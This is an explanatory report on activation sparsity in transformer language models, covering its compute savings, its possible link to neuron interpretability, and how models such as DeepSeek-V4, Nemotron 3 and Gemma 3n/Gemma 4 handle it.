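# Will frontier AI developers adopt activation sparsity, and would it make their models easier to interpret?

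## What is activation sparsity, and who wants it?

A neural network has activation sparsity when most of its neurons output exactly zero for any one input. The term is used mainly for transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. Activation sparsity usually refers to the hidden units of the feed-forward layers. If 5% of a layer's hidden units are non-zero for a given token, the layer is 95% sparse for that token, and a different 5% may be active for the next.

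Engineers and interpretability researchers want activation sparsity for different reasons. Engineers want it because a chip can skip calculations that involve zeros, and most of a model's calculations happen in its feed-forward layers. In larger models, these layers account for over two-thirds of the parameters and over 80% of the arithmetic, according to *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026). Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes internally, want it because a model that uses few neurons at a time might have neurons that each stand for one recognisable thing. It is an open question whether sparsity that reduces computation would also make the model easier to interpret.

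### What a zero saves

The plain feed-forward block has two weight matrices. For an input vector x it computes

`y = W_out f(W_in x)`

W_in turns x into a longer vector with one number per neuron. The activation function f acts on each number separately, and W_out combines the results into an output y of the same length as x. Each neuron has one row of W_in (its input weights) and one column of W_out (its output weights). The neuron adds its activation times its output column to y. When the activation is zero, the neuron adds nothing, so the chip doesn't need to fetch the column or multiply by it.

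Most recent models use a gated block instead, with three matrices. Here x is by custom a row vector:

`h = (x W_u) * f(x W_g)`, then `y = h W_d`

The asterisk means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. A neuron now has a column of W_g (the gate), a column of W_u (the "up" projection) and a row of W_d (the "down" projection). If its entry in h is zero, its row of W_d isn't needed. If the entry is zero because the gate is zero, and the chip computes the gate first, then the column of W_u isn't needed either, because its output would be multiplied by zero. The inference code that Cetin and colleagues wrote computes every gate first, then fetches a column of W_u and a row of W_d only where the gate is non-zero.

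Part of the layer still has to run in full to find the zeros. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper, counts 4 × d_model × d_ff operations per token for the plain block, where d_model is the length of x and d_ff is the number of neurons. With only k neurons active, the count falls to 2 × d_model × (d_ff + k), so skipping zeros saves at most half. In a gated block with three equal matrices, the gate matrix, which accounts for a third of the arithmetic, still runs in full. At 95% sparsity, the gated block would need about 37% of its original arithmetic and the plain block about 53%. Going lower requires a way of guessing the zeros in advance that takes little compute, and measured speedups are smaller than these counts suggest.

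### Exact zeros and near-zeros

The function f determines whether there are any zeros to skip. ReLU returns max(0, z), so every negative input becomes exactly zero. SiLU returns z × 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth curve that approaches zero for very negative inputs but never reaches it. A gated block that uses SiLU is called SwiGLU, and one that uses GELU, a similar smooth curve, is called GeGLU.

The second and third columns below show example results of multiplying by W_g and W_u in a gated block with four neurons.

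| Neuron | x W_g | x W_u | ReLU gate | h with ReLU | SiLU gate | h with SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

With ReLU, the output is twice row 1 of W_d plus row 4. The block is 50% sparse, and the chip doesn't need the values 0.5 and −2 in the third column. With SiLU, all four rows contribute, so the sparsity is zero.

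Engineers can set the small SiLU values to zero in a finished model, but this changes the model's output. Neuron 3, for example, has the most negative gate input of the four, yet its activation is nearly half that of neuron 4 because the up projection multiplied it back up. Zeroing values in a finished model gives post hoc sparsity, while a model that learned with the zeros in place has trained sparsity. In *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) use the term "graded sparsity" for functions like SiLU, which shrink small inputs without eliminating them. Two other ways of getting exact zeros will matter later: squared ReLU, which has ReLU's zeros and squares the positive values, and top-k activation, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

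### Other ways to cut the same bill

Activation sparsity differs from several techniques with similar names or aims. Weight sparsity removes connections permanently, for every input, whereas activation sparsity changes with each token. In a mixture-of-experts model (MoE), a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks and skips the rest entirely. Tasou and colleagues leave MoE out of their survey of sparse kernels because the arithmetic inside the chosen blocks remains dense. Quantization keeps all the multiplications but does them with fewer bits. Distillation trains a smaller model, which takes less computation to run, to imitate a larger one. A developer can combine these techniques with activation sparsity, but each one reduces how much activation sparsity can save.

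### The lazy neuron finding

Much of the current interest goes back to *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, in which Li, You and colleagues at Google (2022) reported that ordinary transformers with ReLU become very sparse during training without any explicit effort to make them so. Other researchers had already noticed sparse activations, but the paper showed how general the effect was. Its main example was T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Before training, about half the activations were non-zero, as expected with random weights. After training, an average of 2.7% were non-zero, or roughly 83 neurons per layer for each token, with layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%.

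Most of the neurons were still in use, even if rarely. In the first layer, which the team checked neuron by neuron, about 93.5% of the neurons were active less than 10% of the time, but every one fired for some token, so none had died. The pattern also held in image models once the team replaced their GELU with ReLU. Deeper and wider models had a lower percentage of active neurons, which appealed to engineers because the potential saving grew with the model.

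Li and colleagues then tried to find out why activations become sparse. They trained image models on random labels, on images of random pixels, and on an endless supply of random images with random labels. In all three cases, activations became far sparser during training. Under 10% of neurons were active in every layer in the first two cases, and up to about 20% were active in some middle layers in the third. The team suspects that the training process itself causes the sparsity, and they prove for a simplified case that the first steps of training reduce positive activations on average.

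Developers later moved from ReLU to gated blocks with smooth activation functions, in which You et al. describe natural sparsity as "largely absent". They switched because the smoother functions improved quality, a benefit Cetin et al. describe as minor but consistent. Hardware gave them little reason to keep ReLU, because GPUs work best on large dense multiplications, and official routines for sparse operations often run slower than dense ones despite doing less arithmetic. Engineers who want activation sparsity today therefore have to add it back with a ReLU gate, a top-k rule or a training penalty on non-zero activations, and write their own low-level programs (kernels) to benefit from it.

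### Why few active neurons might be readable ones

Interpretability researchers have a different problem, which is that many neurons in most language models don't stand for anything in particular. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a neuron that responds to paws, cat heads and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single recognisable thing monosemantic. Someone who sees a polysemantic neuron activate learns little about what the model is doing.

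The usual explanation is superposition. A feature here is a property of the input that the model uses, such as a word being German or a number counting people. There may be far more useful features than neurons. A network can still represent them by giving each feature a direction across many neurons and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes some interference, where one active feature makes others look faintly active too. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in very small networks. They had a network store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but stored extra ones at overlapping angles when the features were usually absent.

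This works because rare features seldom occur together. Two independent features that each occur once in a thousand tokens occur together once in a million, so mixing them up does almost no harm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing directions, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

Features that are sparse in the text make superposition easier, but sparse activation, where only a few of the model's neurons are active at once, might make it harder. If a neuron in a dense layer responds to both cats and cars, later parts of the network can tell which is present from the pattern across thousands of other active neurons. With only eighty active neurons, that pattern carries less information, and one feature can't be spread over several hundred units. *Softmax Linear Units* tests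 an activation function that discourages such spreading. It passes the values (4, 0, 0, 0) through almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter each, so a feature concentrated in one neuron survives better than one spread over four. The share of neurons that people could quickly make sense of rose in most of the models tested, although Elhage and colleagues also found signs that other features had become harder to see.

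None of this guarantees monosemantic neurons. A neuron that is active on 3% of tokens could still respond to thirty unrelated features that each occur on 0.1% of them. In the random-pixel experiment, networks became sparse on images that contained no objects to specialise in, so a low count of active neurons is not by itself evidence that the neurons mean anything. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) both cite work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that polysemantic neurons can arise by accident even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. According to the second paper, one possible cause is sparse regularization, the same family of training penalties that engineers use to get more zeros.

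It is also unclear how much ordinary neurons hinder interpretability. The usual workaround for polysemantic neurons is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on a finished model to re-express its activations in sparser and ideally more meaningful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that language models' ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of units as those from sparse autoencoders. If this result holds widely, training models to be sparse would do less to improve interpretability.

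### The hope, in four parts

Unlike most proposals for more readable models, activation sparsity might appeal to developers because it could save them money. Changing a model's design to make it easier to interpret normally makes it perform worse, and Elhage and colleagues thought that asking companies to spend millions of dollars more for an equally good model would be "a tough sell". Li and colleagues suggested in 2022 that their finding about sparsity could lead to more interpretable networks. Schug (2026) makes the connection more explicit in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*. He shrinks each expert of an MoE model to a single neuron and, in his biggest models, activates less than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters per token. He reports better language modelling for the same compute, and circuits that he could study without training a second network to translate them. But his largest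 models had 4 billion parameters and very small training budgets, and he studied interpretability in a four-layer model trained on stories for small children.

For the hope to come true in the models that matter most, four separate claims have to hold.

1. Developers adopt activation sparsity in their leading models. It has to be worth the trouble on top of MoE, quantization and distillation. For closed models there is the further difficulty that outsiders can seldom check, and have to rely on what the developer says or on inference.
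2. They adopt a kind that helps interpretation. Thresholds applied to a finished model, whole experts switched off and single neurons trained to stay silent can all save money, and there is no reason to expect the same gain in readability from each.
3. It lasts across model generations. The precedent is poor. ReLU transformers had sparsity for nothing, and developers gave it up for a small gain in quality. Tools and findings that depend on sparse neurons would lose much of their use if that happened again.
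4. Researchers get access to the models. Reading neurons requires the weights, or at least the activations. A developer's own staff have both, but a sparse model behind a paid interface is as opaque to everyone else as a dense one.

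## Which activation functions do leading models use?

Most leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, use gated feed-forward blocks with smooth activation functions, so their neurons almost never output exactly zero. Raschka, who keeps a running survey of open-weight designs, counts the move from GELU to SwiGLU among the few refinements that separate DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). *Model casting & Low-parameter gating* (Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta's research lab FAIR, also describes SiLU-gated blocks as standard.

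### What developers have published

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the clearest case. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes MoE models in which every expert is a SwiGLU block with three matrices. During training, DeepSeek caps the gate at 10 and keeps the up projection between −10 and 10. This clamping removes outliers that made training unstable, but it creates no zeros because it leaves small values unchanged. DeepSeek cites OpenAI (2025) for this technique. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models that year, which suggests that they use SwiGLU too.

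Gemma 4 E4B, one of the smaller Gemma 4 models, uses a version of GELU and no MoE, according to Google's configuration file. The file has no entry for gating, but Gemma 3 has gated blocks, so Gemma 4 probably does too.

The evidence for several other families is less direct. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, compares the company's own model with Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. It lists far fewer active parameters than total parameters for each of those three, so they are all MoE models. They presumably use SwiGLU, given the general pattern. Lomeli and colleagues cite Mistral's 2023 model as an example of SiLU gating, and Raschka calls the later Mistral Small 3.1 a standard architecture. NVIDIA's own line is the exception, since *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) specifies squared ReLU.

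| Model | Activation function | Gated? | Dense or MoE | Basis for the activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Flash | SiLU, clamped | Yes | MoE | Developer's report |
| gpt-oss | SiLU, clamped | Yes | MoE | Inference from DeepSeek's credit to OpenAI |
| Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 | SiLU | Yes | MoE | Inference from the general pattern |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | SiLU | Yes | Dense | Inference from an earlier Mistral model |
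| Gemma 4 E4B | GELU | Probably | Dense | Configuration file |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Squared ReLU | Probably not | MoE | Developer's report |

The flagship GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Muse models are closed, so nobody outside the companies can look up the activation function in a configuration file. The available evidence suggests that they use gated smooth functions. OpenAI worked on clamping SwiGLU, Google uses GELU in Gemma, and Meta's researchers use a SiLU-gated model as the baseline to improve on. This evidence is weak because a company's open models may not share the design of its flagship.

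### Why the zeros disappeared

The gated design added a gate and replaced ReLU with a smooth function, and only the second change removes the zeros. Lomeli and colleagues trace the current design partly to Noam Shazeer's 2020 paper, *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, and say that developers gained performance but lost exact zeros when they switched. The performance gain was small, but hardly anyone was using the zeros at the time.

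ReLU can also cause neurons to stop learning during training. When a neuron's input is negative, ReLU's slope is zero, so training doesn't adjust that neuron. If the input is negative for every token, the neuron stops learning and may never recover. SiLU has a small slope for most negative inputs, so a neuron can recover. Lomeli and colleagues list these permanently dead neurons as a risk of training with ReLU from scratch. The risk looks manageable, though, because Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in the T5 layer that they checked one neuron at a time, and NVIDIA has trained several generations of models with squared ReLU.

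After most developers adopted SwiGLU, they designed other parts of their systems around it. DeepSeek's clamp, for example, is specific to SwiGLU. The company's engineers also wrote a single GPU program that runs an MoE layer while data for other experts is still moving between chips. They report that it runs general inference at 1.50 to 1.73 times the speed of strong conventional versions. In their calculations, they assume that each chosen expert runs all three of its matrices in full. To skip zero activations, they would have to rework this heavily tuned program.

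Developers also carry settings over from one model to the next. DeepSeek says that any detail it doesn't specify for V4 follows V3. Both new models in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) start from the finished weights of older ones. A model that starts this way inherits its activation function unless its developers retrain it with another.

### NVIDIA's exception

NVIDIA states that Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 31.6 billion parameters with 3.2 billion active for each token, uses squared ReLU in its MoE layers. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning starts from Nano's weights and keeps its settings, apart from some added prediction layers, so it almost certainly uses squared ReLU too.

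The evidence that the larger Nemotron 3 models use squared ReLU is more indirect. Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, has the same architecture as the smaller Nemotron 3 Super, so evidence about Super bears on both. NVIDIA's engineers took the component that drafts several tokens ahead in Lightning from Super and trimmed its experts. They describe adjusting the experts' up and down matrices and mention no gate matrix. The transplant would also make little sense if Super and Lightning used different activation functions. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes squared ReLU to the Nemotron family as a whole.

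It is less clear why NVIDIA chose squared ReLU. The company gives no reason in its description of Nano's architecture, and Zhu and colleagues note only that the function has proved competitively efficient in language models. NVIDIA's main explanations of why the models are fast don't include skipping zeros. For Ultra, it credits MoE with better accuracy per active parameter, and it credits Mamba layers, which replace most of the attention layers and need less compute, with higher throughput. For Nemotron 3.5, it lists 4-bit quantization, drafting tokens ahead, caching and faster kernels. In NVIDIA's test, quantization alone gives Nemotron 3.5 Super 2.43 times the throughput of the 16-bit version.

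Zhu and colleagues measured the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H-8B, an earlier NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters, and found that 92.73% of activations were zero on average. Even the least sparse of 256 batches of text averaged 91.76%. In a much smaller squared-ReLU model that they tracked during training, sparsity rose from about 50% to 82%. Both results fit the lazy neuron finding.

Zhu and colleagues use these zeros to save memory during training. A network in training has to keep its activations until it computes its corrections, and their method stores only the non-zero values and a map of their positions. This cuts memory per token by about 30% for Nemotron-H and adds at most 1% to the running time at practical lengths. It doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because the layer's matrix multiplications still run in full.

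Software that skips such zeros exists. Lomeli and colleagues mention PowerInfer, a serving system for ReLU models that predicts which neurons will be active, and Zhu and colleagues cite experiments that force squared-ReLU activations into the 2:4 pattern. Neither is evidence that anyone serves a Nemotron model this way. If someone did, about 54% of the feed-forward arithmetic would remain at 92.7% sparsity, because the first of the two matrix multiplications would still have to be done in full.

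Nemotron shows that a large developer can use ReLU-type neurons in competitive models. Interpretability researchers can already download a Nemotron model with trained sparsity above 90%. Nemotron's developer has had very sparse activations for years without making them a selling point.

### Zeroing activations in a finished model

A developer can set the smallest activations in an existing SwiGLU model to zero, ideally with little change to the output. The most systematic test of this is *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026), which covers Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

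Their rule keeps the largest values in a vector, ignoring signs, until they add up to a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. They then lower the share until the model's average accuracy on nine benchmarks falls to 99% of the original. They call the percentage of zeros at that point the critical sparsity. The rule needs no further training, and they regard their results as a lower bound on the sparsity a more tailored method could reach.

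They applied the rule separately to different parts of the block. The "neuron" columns below refer to h, the product of the gate and the up projection, and the "gate" columns refer to the gate alone. All figures are critical sparsity in per cent.

| Model | Neuron, pretrained | Neuron, instruction-tuned | Gate, pretrained | Gate, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | 23 | 23 |
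| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 84 | 53 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 62 | 28 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 69 | 40 | 41 |

Larger models generally tolerate more sparsity, although the trend isn't smooth. The pretrained Qwen2.5 3B reaches 71% sparsity in its neurons, more than the 32B version. Szatkowski and colleagues expect frontier models to become sparser as they grow, but they are extrapolating from models far smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. They also found that individual experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, tolerate about as much sparsity as dense models.

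In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, h has a higher percentage of zeros than the gate, but the zeros in the gate save more arithmetic. Unless zeros in h can be predicted, they save work only in the down matrix, so a share s of them saves s/3 of the arithmetic, or 28% for this model. Zeros in the gate also save work in the up matrix, so a share s of them saves 2s/3. That is 45% for the same model but only 19% for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. To save more, engineers can train a small extra network to predict which neurons matter, but it adds some overhead and makes some wrong guesses.

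Szatkowski and colleagues instead recommend zeroing small entries in the vector that enters each matrix, which lets the model skip work in all three matrices without a predictor. This is less promising for interpretability, because part of the saving comes from zeros in the block's input, whose entries are not neurons.

The 99% criterion is also less strict than it sounds. The benchmarks are mostly short questions about common sense and general knowledge, and the tolerable sparsity varied considerably between them. When the team tested a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length, its score on a broad knowledge test fell faster than the ordinary version's as sparsity increased. The zeros tended to make its answers longer, until they exceeded the length limit. Longer answers also take more computation, which would offset some of the savings from the zeros.

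They see a modest commercial case for activation sparsity, estimating practical speedups of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times. Speculative decoding, in which a fast drafter proposes tokens for the full model to check, gives speedups of up to 4 times without changing the output. They conclude, reasonably given their numbers, that activation sparsity should complement other techniques.

### Converting a finished model

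The other option for an existing model is to replace SiLU with a function that outputs exact zeros and then continue training. Plain ReLU works, but it changes the outputs for positive inputs as well as negative ones. For an input of 1, SiLU gives about 0.73 and ReLU gives 1, so the rest of the network has to adjust to changes in every neuron at once. Lomeli and colleagues use a hybrid that equals SiLU for positive inputs and zero for negative ones, and they add a training penalty on active neurons. They report 90% sparsity, whereas ordinary conversion to ReLU levels off below 80%.

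That is a big improvement on thresholding. Lomeli and colleagues cite Szatkowski and colleagues as finding a critical sparsity of at most 40% for an 8-billion-parameter model. This slightly understates the older method, because 40% is roughly the pretrained Llama's figure for thresholding both the block's input and its neurons. Thresholding the neurons alone reaches 52%. Even so, 90% sparsity leaves about a fifth as many neurons active as 52% does.

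Switching takes a lot of extra training. In the standard version of the experiment, the model trains on 80 tokens per parameter before the switch and 100 after it. For the largest model, with 5.8 billion parameters, the training after the switch comes to about 580 billion tokens. The comparison is fair because the dense baseline gets the same amount of training, but a developer who wanted to convert a finished flagship model would have to add those tokens.

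The loss of quality was small. In the most efficient variant, the prediction error at 90% sparsity was 0.93% above the dense baseline. That is equivalent to about 2% higher perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. This variant also uses a redesigned gate that takes less compute but must be in place from the start of training, so it can't be added to existing models. The simpler conversion can be, and Lomeli and colleagues report that their approach also works on MoE models and on Qwen3-1.7B, which they hadn't trained. The largest model in their main series is far smaller than any flagship model.

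### A barrier or a habit?

DeepSeek's engineers kept SwiGLU when they moved from V3 to V4, although they introduced new attention layers, new connections between layers and a new optimizer, and replaced the function that scores experts for each token. Swapping an activation function at the start of a training run takes very little code, so they probably kept SwiGLU because they didn't expect enough benefit from replacing it.

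Developers might still drop SwiGLU for a reason unrelated to sparsity. Computing it can delay the matrix multiplications around it, so DeepSeek's engineers, drawing on their work on kernels, suggest replacing it with a function that takes little compute and needs no exponential or division. That rules out SiLU, which needs both, but allows ReLU and squared ReLU, so DeepSeek could end up with exact zeros as a side effect. But other functions would meet the same requirement without producing zeros, and the proposal doesn't mention sparsity.

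Switching to squared ReLU carries some technical risk. DeepSeek traced spikes in its training loss to outliers in the MoE layers, and squared ReLU makes large values larger, turning 10 into 100. A developer about to train a model on 30 trillion tokens has good reason to stay with a function that worked last time. If Nemotron 3 Ultra uses squared ReLU, as seems very likely, it is the best evidence that the risk is acceptable. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format and reports accuracy comparable to leading open models. The run did have a divergence that higher precision didn't fix, and outsiders can't tell from this whether the activation function contributed.

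Developers therefore keep the gated design mostly out of habit, though they can change it easily only when they start a new model from scratch. With a finished model, they can either apply thresholds, which give modest savings, or do a lot more training. This could delay activation sparsity by a model generation, but it can't explain a longer absence. NVIDIA, which sells the chips and writes much of the software that runs on them, has had models with over 90% of their activations at zero, yet it credits those models' speed to other things. The harder question is whether those zeros help much on the hardware that developers use.

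## What did Google do with activation sparsity in Gemma 3n and Gemma 4?

In 2025, Google released Gemma 3n, a pair of small open-weight models for phones and laptops, with trained activation sparsity. Google appears to have removed it in Gemma 4. Gemma 3n was not among the most capable models, but it is the clearest known case of a major developer releasing a model with a built-in sparsity target. NVIDIA's squared-ReLU models have more zero activations, but those result from the activation function rather than a target.

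### The setting in Gemma 3n

The smaller model, E2B, has 30 layers. The Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E2B* page lists a sparsity target of 95% for the first ten and zero for the other 20. The *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E4B* page gives the larger model the same ten sparse layers, followed by 25 dense ones. For each token, a sparse layer applies a top-k rule based on this target, keeping about 410 of its 8,192 neurons in E2B and about 820 of its 16,384 in E4B.

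Averaged over the whole network, only 32% of the neurons in E2B and 27% of those in E4B are zero. Skipping the zeros could save 63% of the arithmetic in a sparse layer, but only 21% across all the feed-forward layers in E2B and 18% in E4B.

Google gives no reason for stopping at ten layers. A plausible reason is that making more layers sparse would have lowered the model's quality. Spark Transformer, a paper from Google, notes that an earlier top-k method preserved quality at high sparsity only when it was applied to selected layers. The developers of that method had tested it on a 1-billion-parameter version of PaLM 2, an older Google model.

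### Choosing neurons without sorting

A top-k rule that keeps the largest 5% of several thousand numbers normally has to sort them at least partly, which AI chips do slowly. When You and colleagues trained with the approximate top-k routine in JAX, Google's software for machine learning, training took more than ten times as long, even with the routine set to find only half of the correct entries.

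Spark Transformer's solution, statistical top-k, estimates where the cutoff should fall. It treats the values in a layer as draws from a normal distribution and computes

`threshold = mean + standard deviation × Q(1 − share to keep)`

Q(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution falls. To keep 5% of the inputs, the rule uses Q(0.95), which is 1.645. If the gate inputs for one token have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is −1 + 2 × 1.645, or 2.29. The rule subtracts the threshold from every input and sets negative results to zero, so inputs of 5, 2.5 and 1 become 2.71, 0.21 and 0. These values then go through the activation function, GELU, which returns exactly zero for an input of zero, so the zeros stay zero.

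Computing a mean and a standard deviation takes two passes' worth of simple arithmetic, and Q is a constant once the developer has chosen the share. Subtracting the threshold matters for training because it makes an activation rise smoothly from zero. If the rule only set values below the threshold to zero, a tiny change in the weights could make an activation jump from 0 to 2.29.

The number of active neurons is approximate, because real activations don't follow a normal distribution exactly. They follow one closely at the start of training, because the weights are random. "Spark Transformer" reports that with a target of 8% active neurons, the actual share stayed near 8% until the end of training.

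The rule complicates interpreting individual neurons because its threshold depends on the whole layer. The same gate input can activate a neuron for one token but not for another, whereas with ReLU only the neuron's own input matters. The rule also activates roughly the same number of neurons for every token, regardless of how much there is to represent.

### A predictor from existing parameters

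Statistical top-k alone leaves the gate matrix running in full. Spark Transformer reduces that cost by letting the gate see only part of the input. It splits the token's vector x into a first part x₁ and a second part x₂, and computes

`h = GELU(T(x₁ W₁)) * (x₂ W₂)`, then `y = h W_d`

where T is statistical top-k. This is a gated block in which the gate and the up projection each get about half of the input. The chip multiplies x₁ by W₁ for every neuron, but needs W₂ and W_d only for the neurons that pass the threshold. W₁ therefore acts as the predictor, and it needs no separate training because it is part of the layer.

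Chong You and colleagues tested the design on Gemma 2 2B, an earlier Google model, whose input vector has 2,304 entries. The predictor uses 1,024 of them. Because W₁ and W₂ are each smaller than the matrices they replace, they could widen the layer from 9,216 to 13,824 neurons without adding parameters. About 1,106 of these neurons are active for each token. The feed-forward layers need about 28% of their original arithmetic, compared with 39% for an ordinary gated block with equally sparse gates.

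The team expected the predictor only to reduce arithmetic, but it also improved quality. A version with statistical top-k and no predictor had a clearly higher training loss than Gemma 2, and the gap widened during training. The full design, which included the predictor, did only slightly worse than Gemma 2. Quality was almost the same whether 5% or 10% of neurons were active, but it was worse at 3%.

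Spark Transformer applies the same idea to attention, where each token normally attends to all the earlier tokens within reach. It uses half of the entries in each attention head to score every earlier token with little compute, then attends to at most about 256 of them. This makes attention sparse in tokens and doesn't change the feed-forward neurons. DeepSeek's V3.2 model also selects which tokens to attend to, using a small predictor to narrow a context of 100,000 tokens to 2,048, according to PyTorch's *Beyond Quantization*.

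### What Spark Transformer saved

Chong You and colleagues trained their version of Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion tokens, using the original model's data and training procedure. Its average benchmark score was 0.9% lower than the original's. With a context of 8,000 tokens, it needed 40% as much arithmetic per token as the original, which would make it 2.5 times as fast if running time fell in proportion.

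The measured gains were smaller. On a four-core CPU with prompts of 4,096 tokens, the time to read the prompt fell from 28 to 15 milliseconds per token, a speedup of 1.86 times, and the time to write each new token fell from 141 to 86 milliseconds, or 1.64 times. On a 16-core CPU, the speedup for writing ranged from 1.35 to 1.79 times depending on the prompt's length, and on an NVIDIA T4, a modest data-centre GPU, from 1.25 to 1.40 times. Spark Transformer's speedup therefore depends on the processor and the stage. The 1.79 in the paper's abstract comes from the 16-core CPU.

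These figures combine the gains from sparse feed-forward layers and sparse attention. Most of the gain came from the feed-forward layers for short prompts of around 256 tokens, and from attention for prompts of 4,096 tokens. In long conversations, sparse feed-forward layers alone would therefore give a smaller gain than these figures.

The team also compared Spark Transformer with simpler ways of making Gemma 2 sparse, using models given a sixth of the normal training. ReLU and plain top-k reduced quality a lot, while squared ReLU saved too little arithmetic for their purposes.

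### How much of it reached Gemma 3n?

The connection between Spark Transformer and Gemma 3n is an inference, though a strong one. Both came from Google in the same year and use a top-k rule with a fixed share of active neurons. The Spark Transformer paper never mentions Gemma 3n, and the documentation of Gemma's settings doesn't mention Spark Transformer. Gemma 3n very probably uses statistical top-k or something close to it, since sorting would have made training far too slow.

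Gemma 3n seems to lack the rest of the design. Its published settings have no entry for a predictor that sees part of the input or for a maximum number of attended tokens. If Gemma 3n has no predictor, Google shipped the version of top-k that did worse in You and colleagues' experiment. The damage in Gemma 3n was presumably smaller, because the experiment imposed sparsity on every layer and on attention as well. Even smaller damage would help explain why Google left two-thirds of the layers dense.

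Gemma 3n is an unusual resource for interpretability research because researchers can download a single network with trained sparsity in some layers and none in others. But the sparse layers are all at the start, and early layers do different work from late ones even without sparsity, so differences between the two groups can't be attributed to sparsity alone.

### Why phones are the best case

A phone usually runs a model for one person, generating one token at a time. For each token, the phone has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory, and it uses each weight only once. Reading the weights takes longer than multiplying by them. When the phone skips a neuron, it doesn't have to read that neuron's weights, so sparsity shortens the slowest step. A server that handles many users together loses much of this benefit because their tokens need different neurons.

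Gemma 4 E4B takes up 2.3 GB in Google's compressed format for phones, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). By a rough calculation, reading the weights would limit the model to about 22 tokens per second on a phone that can read 50 GB per second. If its first ten layers had 95% sparsity, as in Gemma 3n, and every weight took the same number of bits, the limit would rise to about 24 tokens per second. With 95% sparsity in all 42 layers, it would rise to about 40.

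So the case for activation sparsity on devices is strong for a model that is sparse throughout and weak for one that is sparse in only ten layers. Even for the first kind, "Spark Transformer" reports speedups on CPUs and a GPU but has no results for a phone. Getting those speedups required modifying two popular programs for running models, gemma.cpp and llama.cpp, and writing a custom GPU kernel. A phone that runs Gemma 3n with ordinary software computes the threshold and then multiplies by all the zeros, so it does slightly more work than it would without sparsity.

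Google also has a weaker incentive to train sparse models for phones than for its own servers. You et al. argue that training a sparse model from scratch pays off because serving usually costs more than training. That is true for a company that runs the model on its own servers. When the model runs on someone's phone, the phone's owner gets the speed and longer battery life, and Google's computing bill stays the same.

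### Gemma 4 has no sparsity setting

Google's configuration file for Gemma 4 E4B has no entry for activation sparsity. The model's GELU blocks are almost certainly gated (GeGLU), given its number of parameters. Google DeepMind gives 3.94 billion parameters for the model's matrix multiplications. Gated blocks, with three matrices per layer, would hold 3.3 billion of these, leaving about 0.6 billion, which is about right for attention and a few smaller parts. If the blocks were ungated, with two matrices per layer, more than a billion parameters would be unaccounted for.

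If a model's configuration file doesn't mention activation sparsity, that is strong evidence that the model doesn't use it, but not proof, because the code could apply it by default. The technical report also suggests that Gemma 4 doesn't use it. Google DeepMind describes its measures for speed and memory there in some detail and doesn't mention sparse activations for any of the five models.

The table compares Gemma 3n and Gemma 4. The last two rows are in billions of multiplications per token and are calculated from the published dimensions, assuming three matrices in every feed-forward layer.

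| | Gemma 3n E2B | Gemma 3n E4B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 30 | 35 | 42 |
| Entries in each token's vector | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,560 |
| Neurons per feed-forward layer | 8,192 | 16,384 | 10,240 |
| Layers with a 95% sparsity target | First 10 | First 10 | None listed |
| Feed-forward multiplications, no skipping | 1.51 | 3.52 | 3.30 |
| Feed-forward multiplications, zeros skipped | 1.19 | 2.89 | 3.30 |

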